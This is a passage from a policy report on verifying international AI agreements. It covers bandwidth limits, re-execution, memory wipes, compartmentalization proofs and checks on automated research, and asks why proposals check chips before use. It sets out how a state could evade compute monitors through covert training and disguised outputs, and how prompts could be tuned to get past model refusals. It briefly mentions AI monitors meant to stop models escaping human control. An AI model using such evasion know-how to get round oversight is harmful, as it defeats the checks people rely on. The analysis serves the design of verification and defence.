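A would face two obstacles. The monitored servers need regular copies of the secret model, and B may have limited the speed of their connections. Clymer assumes a limit of 100 kilobytes a second for each rack, a cabinet holding the equivalent of about 100 NVIDIA H100 chips, and a model divided into independent parts of 3 gigabytes. Loading one part takes

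3,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 30,000 seconds,

or a little over eight hours. Developers normally update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but Clymer thinks a delay of hours would probably do little harm.

A also has to send the attempts out. They come from the secret model, so they won't match when an inspector re-executes them with the approved one. But in the prototypes Clymer considered, about 1 per cent of the approved model's own outputs don't match either, because of the rounding differences described earlier. A could send out its best 1 per cent of attempts and pass off the mismatches as rounding differences.

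This second workaround seems less convincing than the first. Clymer also cites evidence that performance starts to fall when training uses only one attempt in 16, so keeping only one in 100 would presumably put A at some disadvantage. If operators adopt the exact matching that Cankaya demonstrated on a small model, most of the honest errors would also disappear.

A simpler version of the scheme has no mismatches to hide. A could ask the approved model to solve a million programming problems, keep the solutions that work, and train the secret model on them. Re-execution would confirm that the approved model produced every answer. The secret model would probably learn more slowly from the approved model's attempts than from its own, especially once it surpassed the approved model. But B could catch this version only by finding out what the answers were used for, and a software company might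 ask a million programming questions for ordinary reasons.

### How tight can a bandwidth limit be?

Communication limits work because copies of a model in training must exchange updates about as large as the model, while a model answering requests exchanges only text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that each group of chips holding a copy of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second in training and 1 megabyte a second in inference.

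They also tested much smaller models on two servers with two chips each. Training sent an average of about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, while answering text requests sent about 10 kilobytes a second, 100,000 times less. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes.

The researchers then tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers train separately for many steps before combining their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second were still easy to distinguish from inference.

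More determined evasion might succeed. Clymer reports that developers can exchange updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss of quality, and can compress each update by a factor of about 100. If the two savings multiplied, traffic would fall by a factor of 200,000, which is more than the difference in the test. The savings may well not multiply for the largest models, and Clymer calls both methods only plausible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines the related danger that developers could spread a frontier-scale training run over scattered hardware to avoid registration and monitoring.

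Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitor would be trivial to deceive because it runs as software on the prover's own machines. A physical limit on the cable would be harder to bypass. But they warn that limits of either kind may not stop reinforcement learning, a question they left for later work.

Whether Clymer's first obstacle is serious depends on how low B can set the limit without disrupting ordinary use. Proposed limits differ by a factor of more than 1,000. In *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing, a start-up that tests verification methods, suggests the loosest limit. The last column below is calculated from the limits.

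| Proposal | Limit | Basis | Time to load 3 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 kilobytes a second per rack | Google's average text traffic, about 20 kilobytes a second per rack | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte a second between two-chip servers | Tests on four chips | 50 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes a second per rack | At least twice the heaviest permitted traffic in its model | 24 seconds |

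Clymer's figure is probably too low for a busy rack, because it averages Google's traffic over all the company's AI chips, including any that were idle or training. Lucid's figure is high enough to allow requests full of images, but it would also let A load a new part of the secret model in less than half a minute. A treaty that allowed only text could use a much lower limit, though it would forbid a lot of harmless work.

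Lucid's design adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, so that racks can't easily pass intermediate results to one another. Lucid estimates that pre-training a model ten times larger than today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. An AI system produced that estimate, and nobody has built or attacked the design yet. Lucid claims less protection against training smaller models and against entirely new training methods. Random routing would also be a weaker defence against Clymer's scheme, because A wants the same secret model on every rack.

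### Wipes, accounts and compartments

Clymer thinks any one of three stricter measures would probably make the scheme impractical with current algorithms:

- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes, before A can finish loading its model
- showing that declared requests account for more than 95 per cent of the servers' computation or memory
- reducing the share of output that could carry hidden data from 1 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent

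Wiping memory by filling it with random numbers, as described earlier, is still too slow. Based on tests on smaller hardware, Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that it would take 43 minutes for the working memory of one tray of NVIDIA GB200 chips, and over 24 hours with the disks included. The disks are slow because they can't sustain their advertised speed. The firm's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160, so filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes.

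Even without disks, a wipe takes 43 minutes, far longer than the few minutes Clymer wants between wipes. A server that worked for two hours between wipes would lose about 26 per cent of its time, and A could still load 720 megabytes in those two hours at 100 kilobytes a second. Operators could keep the disks outside the racks and reload the approved model over a fast line after each wipe, but they would still have to make the wipe itself shorter.

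The second measure is a stricter version of the computing-time accounting described earlier. It uses re-execution to estimate how much time the declared requests need. If less than 5 per cent of the computing time is unexplained, the monitored servers add little to the computing power A already has in its secret data centres.

The third measure depends on exact matching and on how much leaks through other channels. At Clymer's limit of 100 kilobytes a second, 0.01 per cent is 10 bytes a second. A leak of one kilobit (125 bytes) a second, the level Cankaya considers achievable, would exceed this if it all came from one rack. Clymer found no prototype that reached any of the three thresholds, but later added that the second and third were probably workable and that some prototypes would probably follow within months.

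*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes checking how much data and computation each output required. The party being checked first commits to a fixed copy of the model and its code. Every output must then be reproducible from that copy with only a small amount of further data and a limited amount of computation. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally meets this requirement and that frontier training can't, even with algorithms designed to cheat.

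In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors compared the size of a conversation with the data needed for training. A conversation of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens requires a million times as much data, so its final result can't qualify as one output. A could divide the training into small steps, but each step depends on the updated weights and other records from the previous step. For Kimi K3, a large open model, these weights and records take up 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the conversation.

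This would also catch the secret model's attempts in Clymer's scheme, since they depend on weights that aren't in the fixed copy, and B would not have to read any text. The main open question is whether A could shrink the updates enough to fit within the limits, and the gap of several million leaves a large margin for that. But the approved model's own solutions to programming problems would pass, because A produces them just as it would in ordinary use.

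### When the model is the researcher

Suppose A asks the approved model to invent a better training method. The model reads papers, writes code and suggests experiments, all in text that fits within a tight bandwidth limit. Wiping the server doesn't stop the research, because A keeps the notes elsewhere and sends them with the next request. Each answer needs little data and computation, and re-execution confirms that the approved model wrote it. These tests all give the correct result, but B learns nothing about the research from them.

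The research could also weaken the tests. Clymer sees no fundamental reason why training must always need so much more communication than inference. If A used its approved model to find a way to compress updates a further thousandfold, A might later be able to train within the limits.

Some research might not need a large training run. Ansari points out that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. A could get a stronger system by improving the scaffold, the software around the approved model. Cankaya would therefore put scaffolds on the approved list as well as models. This would stop A from using a new scaffold in monitored data centres, but A could still use a scaffold approved for general programming to design a new one.

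*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya doubts that measures such as the share of computing power used for training would be enough to guard against covert AI development, and wants evidence of each piece of work.

With that evidence, B could detect automated research more easily than many other prohibited uses, because it uses a lot of text. Suppose A runs 10,000 research agents that each process 50 tokens a second, or about 43 billion tokens a day in total. If A's data centres together processed 480 trillion tokens a month, the figure that Clymer uses for Google, the agents would account for about one token in 370. B would then need to sample only about 1,100 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least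 one from the research, assuming A's requests were all of similar length. B would need about 11,000 records if an inspector recognised only one in ten of those from the research.

Research sessions may also be easier to recognise than influence campaigns. An agent that works on a training program for several days will read file names, error messages and experimental results that show what the program does. But A could split the work into pieces. A request to speed up the multiplication of large tables of numbers could come from a weather service as easily as from an AI laboratory. Many permitted users also work on AI, including students, hospitals that adapt small models, and AI safety researchers. An inspector would have to distinguish their work from research the treaty forbids, and the same experiment might serve both.

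The agents' ideas also need testing, which leaves evidence outside the conversations. A might test them by training small models, and B could look for chips assigned to that work. This is harder than finding one large training run, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limits don't prevent training inside a group of connected chips. Clymer suggests that a developer could use each rack to train a model about the size of GPT-3 (released in 2020) every few hours and send out only the results. B might still detect these experiments through re-execution or by checking how much computation each output used. B could also examine budgets and staff lists, and interview researchers about who decides what the agents work on.

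### How much research do models already do?

AI companies report that their models already do a substantial part of the work of AI research. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, or over 90 per cent, according to The Decoder. An outsider would need Anthropic's records to find out what it counted. Writing code is only part of research, and neither figure shows who chose the experiments or interpreted the results.

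Outsiders can count changes to public code for themselves. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public commits, or saved changes, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This suggests that programmers use Claude Code widely, but not that it does research.

Lermen (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent probability that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen advises caution about such company statements. A company that defines its own goal can also decide when it has reached it, so a verifier would want outsiders to test the systems.

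METR's tests offer some independent support. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length has grown quickly for several years, but the tasks have clearer goals than most research.

The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much of the code, which suggests that people still limit the pace. But even a model that only does the engineering matters to a verifier. A treaty that banned only AI-led research would let A use a million AI programmers under human direction, and might barely slow A.

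### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later rose to 1,224. The letter, which Clark signed and reproduced, warns that progress may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

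The Decoder describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if necessary, and Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't ask for a pause, define automated AI development or propose a limit on it, so an inspector would have nothing in it to check yet.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* turns the request into three example claims that outsiders could check: that a group of chips only runs inference, that the model used for internal AI research is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. The second claim comes closest to covering automated research. Checking it would stop A from giving its researchers a secret, stronger model, but A could still run as many copies of the approved one as it liked.

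To limit the amount of research, the countries would have to agree on a measure, such as a cap on the computing power each laboratory gives to research agents. They could also require laboratories to run these agents under separate, declared accounts. B could verify the declared total with the methods for accounting for computing time, then sample A's other accounts for research disguised as ordinary work. If the cap covered only research that makes models more capable, someone would have to decide which projects counted, and A would have a reason to describe its projects as safety research. A cap on all AI research would be easier to check, but it would also slow the work on oversight that the letter is meant to allow time for.

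B would also need people inside A's laboratories who could report undeclared research. The letter suggests that many employees of American companies worry about the pace of AI development, but it gives no evidence about laboratories elsewhere. Insiders may also become less useful as automation advances. In the last of three futures that Anthropic considers possible, according to The Decoder, AI systems improve themselves with full autonomy. A laboratory whose models do the research may need only a few loyal administrators, rather than hundreds of researchers who could report violations.

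## Why do most proposals check chips, training and models before use?

A ban on automated AI research is a rule about use, and so is the ban on influence campaigns that country B suspects country A of breaking. Yet under most published proposals, verifiers would first locate chips, then look for large training runs, then determine which model is running and what it can do, and check use last, if at all. This order could mean that verifiers should check use later, that use is harder to check, or that misuse matters less. An argument for one of these claims doesn't automatically support the other two.

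### What the proposals put first

Scher and Thiergart examine three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips aren't doing a large training run, and verifying that a model's evaluations are authentic. None of these concerns what people do with a model. But they say they chose these goals mainly to illustrate the range of verification methods, not because the goals are the most desirable. They suggest that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous deployment as well as development, perhaps by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use. They discuss limits on training instead because nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to say what a safety case should contain. They also call monitoring inference "critical to many policy goals".

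MIRI's *Summary*, an informal restatement of their report, keeps the same three goals. Near the end, it first mentions monitoring every deployed copy, which it describes as difficult but maybe possible if a small number of data centres hold the weights securely.

Scher and three MIRI colleagues later wrote a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which does rank the risks. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s must be in a monitored facility. Article VII lists methods inspectors may use there, such as installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

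Article VII's stated aim is to prevent "prohibited activities, such as large-scale AI training". That wording could cover a prohibited use, but the limits the article allows on how chips operate serve mainly to separate inference from training. Scher and his colleagues write in their notes that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They call the difficulty of monitoring inference "unclear". AI companies already do some of this monitoring, but Scher and his colleagues leave open whether it is comprehensive and whether it would stay reliable as models improve.

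The draft treaty also states more clearly than the other proposals that misuse matters less than losing control of AI. It lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance and propaganda among the risks from advanced AI, but says humanity could probably survive them. It ranks a superintelligence with the wrong goals as worse because people might never regain control. That ranking depends on a forecast about superintelligence that many experts dispute. Someone who finds the forecast unlikely has no reason to rank influence campaigns below loss of control.

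Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, also begins with chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side may audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Equipment that shows each side what the other's data centres are doing would take one to two years to develop. Companies could then train new models up to a limit on ability, which both countries would raise at the same time.

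Plan A treats misuse as important but adds much of its monitoring of use later, as the models improve. By the mid-2030s, when the models match the best human experts, AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything they do and refer anything suspicious to people. This is mainly to stop the models from escaping human control. But the countries also restrict AI-driven economic growth to special zones that everyone monitors, partly because someone could use technology developed to cure cancer to make a biological weapon.

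Other proposals are narrower in scope. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which excludes many harmful uses without ranking them as less important. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, includes a model's "uses at inference time" among the claims a verifier might check, alongside training runs and safety tests.

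The case for this order combines several arguments, which support different conclusions:

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| B has to know about the chips, copies and model first | Checking use later |
| Chips are few and visible, while purposes are neither | Use is harder to check |
| A limit on a model's abilities limits the harm from any use | Misuse matters less, while models are weak enough |
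| B can verify safeguards instead of reading conversations | Checking use matters less, if the safeguards work |
| Checks on use cost the most privacy | Use is harder to check, because states won't agree to it |
| National law already punishes many harmful uses | A treaty can leave some uses to the police |

### Does B have to find the chips first?

Suppose B had an inspector that recognised every prohibited conversation it read, and could apply it to 98.5 per cent of A's chips. If A knew which chips B had missed, it would run its influence campaign on those, and the inspector would catch nothing. Until B knows about nearly every chip and every copy of the model, reading conversations does little to catch a state that hides its violations, which is a good argument for finding the chips first.

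But a search that is thorough enough for a rule about training may not be thorough enough for a rule about use. Under Plan A, 15,000 of every million chips could stay hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on the hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, as assumed earlier, those 15,000 chips could produce

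15,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens a day

from the first day. Plan A can tolerate the hidden chips because it aims to delay superintelligence. B can't tolerate them if it wants to stop A from writing posts.

The draft treaty has the same problem on a smaller scale. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and A could keep them outside the monitored facilities. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes

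10²⁴ / (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 125 million seconds,

or about four years. (The same chips could pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about two weeks, so the limit isn't watertight for training either.) Used for inference, they could write about 19 million short posts a day. To enforce its ban on influence campaigns, B would have to look for single servers.

Not every verifier has to start with chips, either. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 espionage campaign without knowing where anyone else's chips were, because the group used Anthropic's own service. A regulator that oversees a company like Anthropic can start with the company's records of requests and answers. It would need to find hidden chips only if it suspected the company of running a secret service elsewhere. Verification depends most on chips when rival states are checking each other, and most of these proposals were written for that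 case.

### Chips are easier to count than purposes

AI chips depend on very few companies. According to the notes in the draft treaty, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count most new AI chips, although China is developing its own supply chain. B could not monitor an influence campaign in this way, because a campaign needs no special supplier.

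This advantage may not last. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, then in five years it would take

10,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 41 chips.

Counting chips would then be almost as hard as finding the server that runs A's campaign. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by limiting training and restricting research into better training methods.

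That restriction weakens the case for leaving use until last, because inspectors can't enforce it by counting chips and have to find out what researchers are working on. The draft treaty relies on intelligence services, interviews and whistleblowers. According to the draft, this should be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people are likely to have the necessary skills. So even a treaty built around chips would require investigating people's purposes from the start, though not reading everyone's conversations.

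B could investigate influence campaigns in a similar way, though this would be harder. Running a campaign with an approved model takes far less skill than inventing a new training method, so B couldn't interview everyone in A who might be able to do it. It could still protect a whistleblower who works in the office that creates fake citizens, without waiting for a full count of A's chips.

### Do weaker models make misuse less important?

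The best reason to worry less about use is that limiting what a model can do has a large advantage over prohibiting particular uses. A model that can't design a dangerous pathogen can't help anyone design one, whatever they tell it about their job. The limit also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet, and B gets this protection without reading any conversations.

But it works only if the limit is below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and that level depends on the use. Designing a new pathogen may require a much better model than A has, but A's current model can already write a friendly post in the voice of a retired teacher. A would still have everything it needed for its campaign even if a treaty stopped all AI progress.

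The draft treaty would also leave many existing models in use, because it is meant to preserve access to current AI applications. By its estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, both above the limit for new models. People have already downloaded the weights of both, so a limit on training comes too late to restrict what these models can do.

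Scher and his colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe just by answering requests, governments have to control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive. They thought the monitoring problem was easier in August 2025 because existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is more than a year old, and AI companies have since reported that their models do a large part of the engineering in AI research. Anyone relying on the judgement should test it again with current models.

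That judgement also concerned only one dangerous use. A month later, in September 2025, Anthropic detected GTG-1002. The group's break-ins showed that people could use a model already on sale to do serious harm, though the break-ins were not a catastrophe on the scale that the draft treaty is meant to prevent. No limit on later training would have stopped them.

A country that wants to limit what AI models can do also has to measure it. MIRI acknowledges that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Meeting the third of Scher and Thiergart's goals would show B that it had tested the right model, but not that the test had found everything the model could do. Limiting training operations instead avoids these tests, but the limit would have to keep falling as better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations.

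### Can B rely on safeguards instead?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could agree on principles for how their models behave, including a refusal to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. B would then check that A runs only the approved model and rely on the model to refuse prohibited requests, so nobody would have to read A's conversations.

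B could test the refusals before approving the model. If B sends 3,000 prohibited requests and the model refuses them all, B can be 95 per cent confident that the model refuses at least 99.9 per cent of requests of the kind in the test. But A won't choose its requests at random. It can try thousands of wordings in private until one works, and then use that wording 100,000 times a day.

MIRI calls such behaviour rules "far from reliable" as a safeguard and says that nothing yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights from getting around them. Country A has the weights, but B could at least use re-execution to detect answers from a copy that A had retrained to remove the refusals. A would then have to look for misleading prompts that get past the original model's refusals.

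Safeguards are most useful where the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. The model can refuse such requests without knowing who is asking, although it would also refuse an approved laboratory. The model has no reason to refuse the retired teacher, since the request and the answer are both harmless by themselves. So B could reasonably rely more on safeguards for weapons requests and spend its limited reading capacity on uses that a model can't recognise. It would still need to check that the safeguards were switched on, because an error like Anthropic's eleven-month gap could disable them without anyone noticing.

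### Privacy and the places that need checking most

A verifier can get some evidence of training from power use and network traffic without seeing any text, but a person or program has to read the text to judge what a model is being used for. Even Plan A's registration and inspection of chips drew the surveillance objection described earlier, and reading everyone's conversations would probably meet much stronger resistance.

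One way the draft treaty deals with secrecy is by allowing for less physical access by foreign inspectors and more reliance on automatic equipment at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. A's generals might refuse to sign without this concession. But the offices most likely to run a covert campaign would then be among the most lightly inspected.

Under *Article VII*, an online version of the same article from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an international agency would rerun declared work at its own facility. A might accept this for a weather model, but probably not for its intelligence service's conversations. A note to the article says that the agency should receive only the information it needs. That information can exclude the text for a rule about training, but for a rule about use, the most B can offer is to keep the text in a sealed environment and release only a verdict.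 Privacy concerns therefore make use harder to check and give B a reason to try less intrusive methods first, but they aren't evidence that a secret campaign would do B less harm.

### What the police can already do

Fraud and extortion are crimes in most countries, whether or not the criminal uses AI. If a gang in country A uses an approved model to cheat pensioners, A's police have reason to investigate, and the victims can tell them what happened. A treaty could reasonably leave such cases to national law. Checking domestic companies may also take less equipment. MIRI notes that some methods designed for treaties would be excessive for domestic regulation, because companies tend to be less hostile than rival states and less willing to break the law.

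National law helps B much less when the offender is A's government. Writing posts in the names of invented foreigners may not be a crime in A, and even if it is, A's prosecutors may decide not to pursue their own intelligence service. The victims may not complain either, since people who read a convincing fake post don't know it is fake. The treaty can therefore leave much private crime to national law, but not the campaign that B is worried about.

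### Cankaya starts from the hardest case

Cankaya works in the same MIRI team as Scher but approaches the problem from the other end. For him, the hardest violation to defend against is an approved model that A covertly runs for a prohibited use, and a system that can detect it can also detect the easier violations. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When A misuses an approved model, the chips, the weights and the power use all look normal. Only the content of the work is different.
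2. To catch this, B needs a record that identifies each piece of work uniquely, and has to be able to explain the data leaving the building by rerunning that work.
3. If A runs an unapproved model, its answers won't match when the approved one repeats the work.
4. If A trains a model in secret, some of the traffic or memory contents will have no explanation in the declared work.

Cankaya also expects coarse totals, such as the computation used to train a model or the share of computing power spent on training, to reveal little about compliance with the rules he has in mind. A's campaign of 100,000 requests a day, for instance, would add about 0.0006 per cent to the 17 billion requests in the earlier example, so A's totals would look the same with or without it. B couldn't answer its question with equipment that measures only totals, however accurate the equipment became.

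The argument assumes re-execution, which exposes the unapproved model and the secret training in steps 3 and 4. B could install the taps, rerun the work and catch both violations without judging a conversation's purpose. Conversely, a company that reads conversations on its own service may catch a fraudster without being able to prove to an outsider which model answered. Detecting misuse therefore doesn't automatically detect everything else, though it does in Cankaya's design because that design already includes the other checks.

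Cankaya's design also needs the earlier steps. Guards have to control who enters the data centre, and inspectors have to check the cables, so B must know where the data centre is. Cankaya and the draft treaty differ more about what B should prepare to check than about what B should do first. Cankaya would collect enough evidence at the start to check almost any rule later, though he asks whether this is "trying too much".

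A commenter on *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, argued that making a whole fleet repeatable is very different from making one model repeatable, because some operations have no repeatable version, suppliers keep parts of their software secret, and any update can stop a rerun from matching the original. The commenter expected the burden to fall on harmless and forbidden work alike, which would give operators a reason to move serious work to unmonitored chips.

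*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) answers part of this objection by reproducing the rounding differences described earlier, so operators may not need to replace every operation. But the objection also covers all training and other software, which a successful test of inference doesn't address. A treaty that allowed only a short list of approved models in monitored data centres would leave far less software to reproduce. It would also have to keep A from moving work to hidden chips, so B would again need to find those chips.

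### Recording use before judging it

Early equipment choices affect what B can check later. Power readings give B only clues about whether A is training a model, and a speed limit on the cables can make training much harder, but neither records what A's ministries asked a model. If B later wanted to check for influence campaigns, it would have to negotiate for new equipment, and A would know why B wanted it.

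A network tap can help with both the early checks and later checks on use. The hashes in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* are meant to show that the operator ran no undeclared work, which is an early check, but they also commit the operator to the exact requests and answers. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a workshop mostly agreed on a similar first product, in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it with devices added to the data centre and a group of computers that can send out very little data. Countries that installed this could later add an inspector for prohibited uses without rewiring the building.

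B can't create hashes retroactively, so if the countries spend three years counting chips and only then install taps, B will have no way to test A's account of what its models did in those years. They could instead install the taps as they locate each data centre, and agree later on how to judge the records. Until then, A would have to keep the plain text of at least a random sample, as in the storage compromise described earlier.

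B can start looking for the campaign itself without waiting for any of this. It can collect suspicious posts, ask other countries' cloud companies who rented the servers behind them, and offer protection to witnesses. These methods may find only part of what A does, but they work on models that already exist and need no agreement with A about its chips.
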